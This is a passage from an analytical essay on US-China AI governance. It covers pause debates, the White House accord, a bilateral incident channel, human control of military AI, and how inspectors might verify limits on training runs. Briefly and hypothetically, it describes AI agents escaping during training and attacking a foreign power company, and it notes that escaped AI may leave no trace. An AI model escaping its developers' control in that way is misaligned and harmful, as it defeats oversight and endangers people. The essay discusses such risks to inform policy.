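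Some critics think pacing does far too little. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development urgently and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and called for researchers to leave the "default path". For someone who accepts Ansari's view, putting evaluators inside the companies is not enough, because it would help them monitor the race without stopping it.

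Other critics doubt that a general slowdown is necessary. Mark Zuckerberg implied as much in September, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent, because a company can hold back a system that fails its tests without agreeing that everyone should slow down.

Chinese experts made a similar distinction at a forum in Hong Kong, after Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November urging caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He proposed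 treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting.

Aviation supports the case for pauses, perhaps more than Gong intended. Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator certifies it, and regulators can ground the type after accidents. In March 2019, after two crashes, China became the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and American regulators kept it out of service for 20 months. Another speaker in Hong Kong, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, agreed with Amodei that recursive self-improvement had already begun. The two sides therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether to slow the whole industry or only the systems that look unsafe.

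### What Washington asked of developers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking some companies to let the government examine powerful new AI models 30 days before public release, according to the editors' note to Niall Ferguson's essay *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026). The administration had planned a stronger order for May. Ferguson, a historian, argues in the essay that the AI race lacks and needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that steadied the Cold War.

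A review at that stage could catch a model that helps criminals break into computers or make biological weapons. It would come too late to prevent some forms of loss of control, because the developer would already have trained the model and might have used it internally for months. Officials who wanted to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to examine training and internal testing as well as the finished product.

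On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI risk, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". He later chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

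The accord is compatible with Trump's refusal to slow down, because it covers how companies manage their work and does not limit how fast they go. On the day he signed it he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, though he also said, "we have to watch it".

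Auditors could still be useful. They might find that a company had relaxed its monitoring, and a board that ignored their warning would be in a weak position if someone later sued. But an auditor needs a standard, and the companies have written most of the existing ones. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. A legal requirement would help with the problem of conditional restraint among American companies, since each would know that its domestic competitors had to meet it too, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

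### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping first discussed AI in 2026 at their May meeting in Beijing. A few days later China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, just before Xi visited Washington.

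*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that those talks produced a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Mistrust was an obvious obstacle, since Americans were accusing Chinese companies of stealing their AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both the next day. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

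The governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said they had agreed on the term "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Their stated aims also differed. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, whereas Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

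*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. This aim is modest but useful, because a government can explain how it tests for a dangerous ability without revealing how to build a model that has it. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the countries had set the next round for 27 November.

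Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but his wording varied. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming drones would break the first rule but probably not the other two.

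The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The article does not report a military agreement, and VOA notes that neither government put one in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described a much wider but less detailed commitment.

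| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | Talks on risks and benefits, continuing in November | The same | Whether it will produce any commitments |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed | Agreed | Which incidents count and what each side must tell the other |
| **Human control** | Required for military decisions, or at least major ones | AI in general should stay under human control | What counts as control, and how anyone would check |

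Governments can sometimes bind themselves without a written treaty. In 1933 an international court held Norway to a promise about Greenland that its foreign minister had made orally to a Danish diplomat. But the minister had given a clear answer to a specific request, and Denmark could prove what he said. In Bessent's account, China has no obligation as clear as Norway's, and China has not publicly confirmed the account.

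Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even a detailed agreement would be hard to monitor. An inspector could find an "approve" button without learning whether an officer had thought before pressing it. A weapon's software could also require approval during an inspection but not in a war.

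### Making the incident channel work

A channel for reporting AI incidents between governments could keep one country from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped during training and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and help stop it before China retaliated.

But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. To be convincing, Washington would have to provide evidence, such as the agents' logs, which might reveal weaknesses in American systems. The two governments would therefore need to agree beforehand on what evidence to share and how to protect it.

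Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries a more detailed list of questions for the governments to settle, from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster: what counts as a serious risk, how quickly they must report it, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them stays silent. In Shenzhen two months later, it was still unclear what the arrangement would cover and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

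Governments do not always communicate during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Later that year governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Radiation makes such accidents hard to hide, but an AI that has escaped its developers' control may leave no trace that another country can recognise.

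### What inspectors would have to observe

A verified limit on AI development would need evidence about several things:

- **The chips.** Inspectors need a register of who owns advanced chips and where they are, and a way to look for hidden ones.
- **The work.** They have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one for customers, since the same computers can do both.
- **The model's abilities.** They need to test it before and during internal use, because the amount of computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.
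- **The role of AI in research.** A limit on recursive self-improvement requires access to records of which experiments AI systems designed and who approved them.

The first two are the most promising. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would take records from a sample of chips and check whether they matched the developer's account of its work. The sample could be small. If 1 per cent of registered chips were working on a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. This method would not find unregistered chips.

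They would also have to work quickly. A large training run might need 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that American rules have used to identify the most powerful models. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about ten months to finish it, and 100,000 would take about one. An annual inspection could catch the smaller cluster before it finished, but the larger one could complete a run between visits.

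A limit on total computing power would miss some of the work that worried developers in 2026. OpenAI's September pause covered models that used tools, and Anthropic's pause covered particular training environments. Inspectors could detect that work only with access to software and records that governments and companies want to keep secret. A first agreement might therefore resemble the 1963 test ban and cover only the largest training runs, even though other dangerous work would continue.

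Even limited inspections can build more confidence than friendly statements. In the assurance game described earlier, a government had to be more than 75 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. Suppose its confidence starts at 60 per cent, and inspectors who never accuse an honest rival visit and find nothing. If they would catch a cheating rival nine times out of ten, the government's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. If they would catch one only half the time, it should rise to exactly 75 per cent, which is not quite enough.

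Goodwill also depends on who is in office. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that their countries would have no trouble while the two of them were in power, according to The Straits Times. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a state that gave up a lead in AI because of that friendship might be unable to regain the lead under his successor. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.
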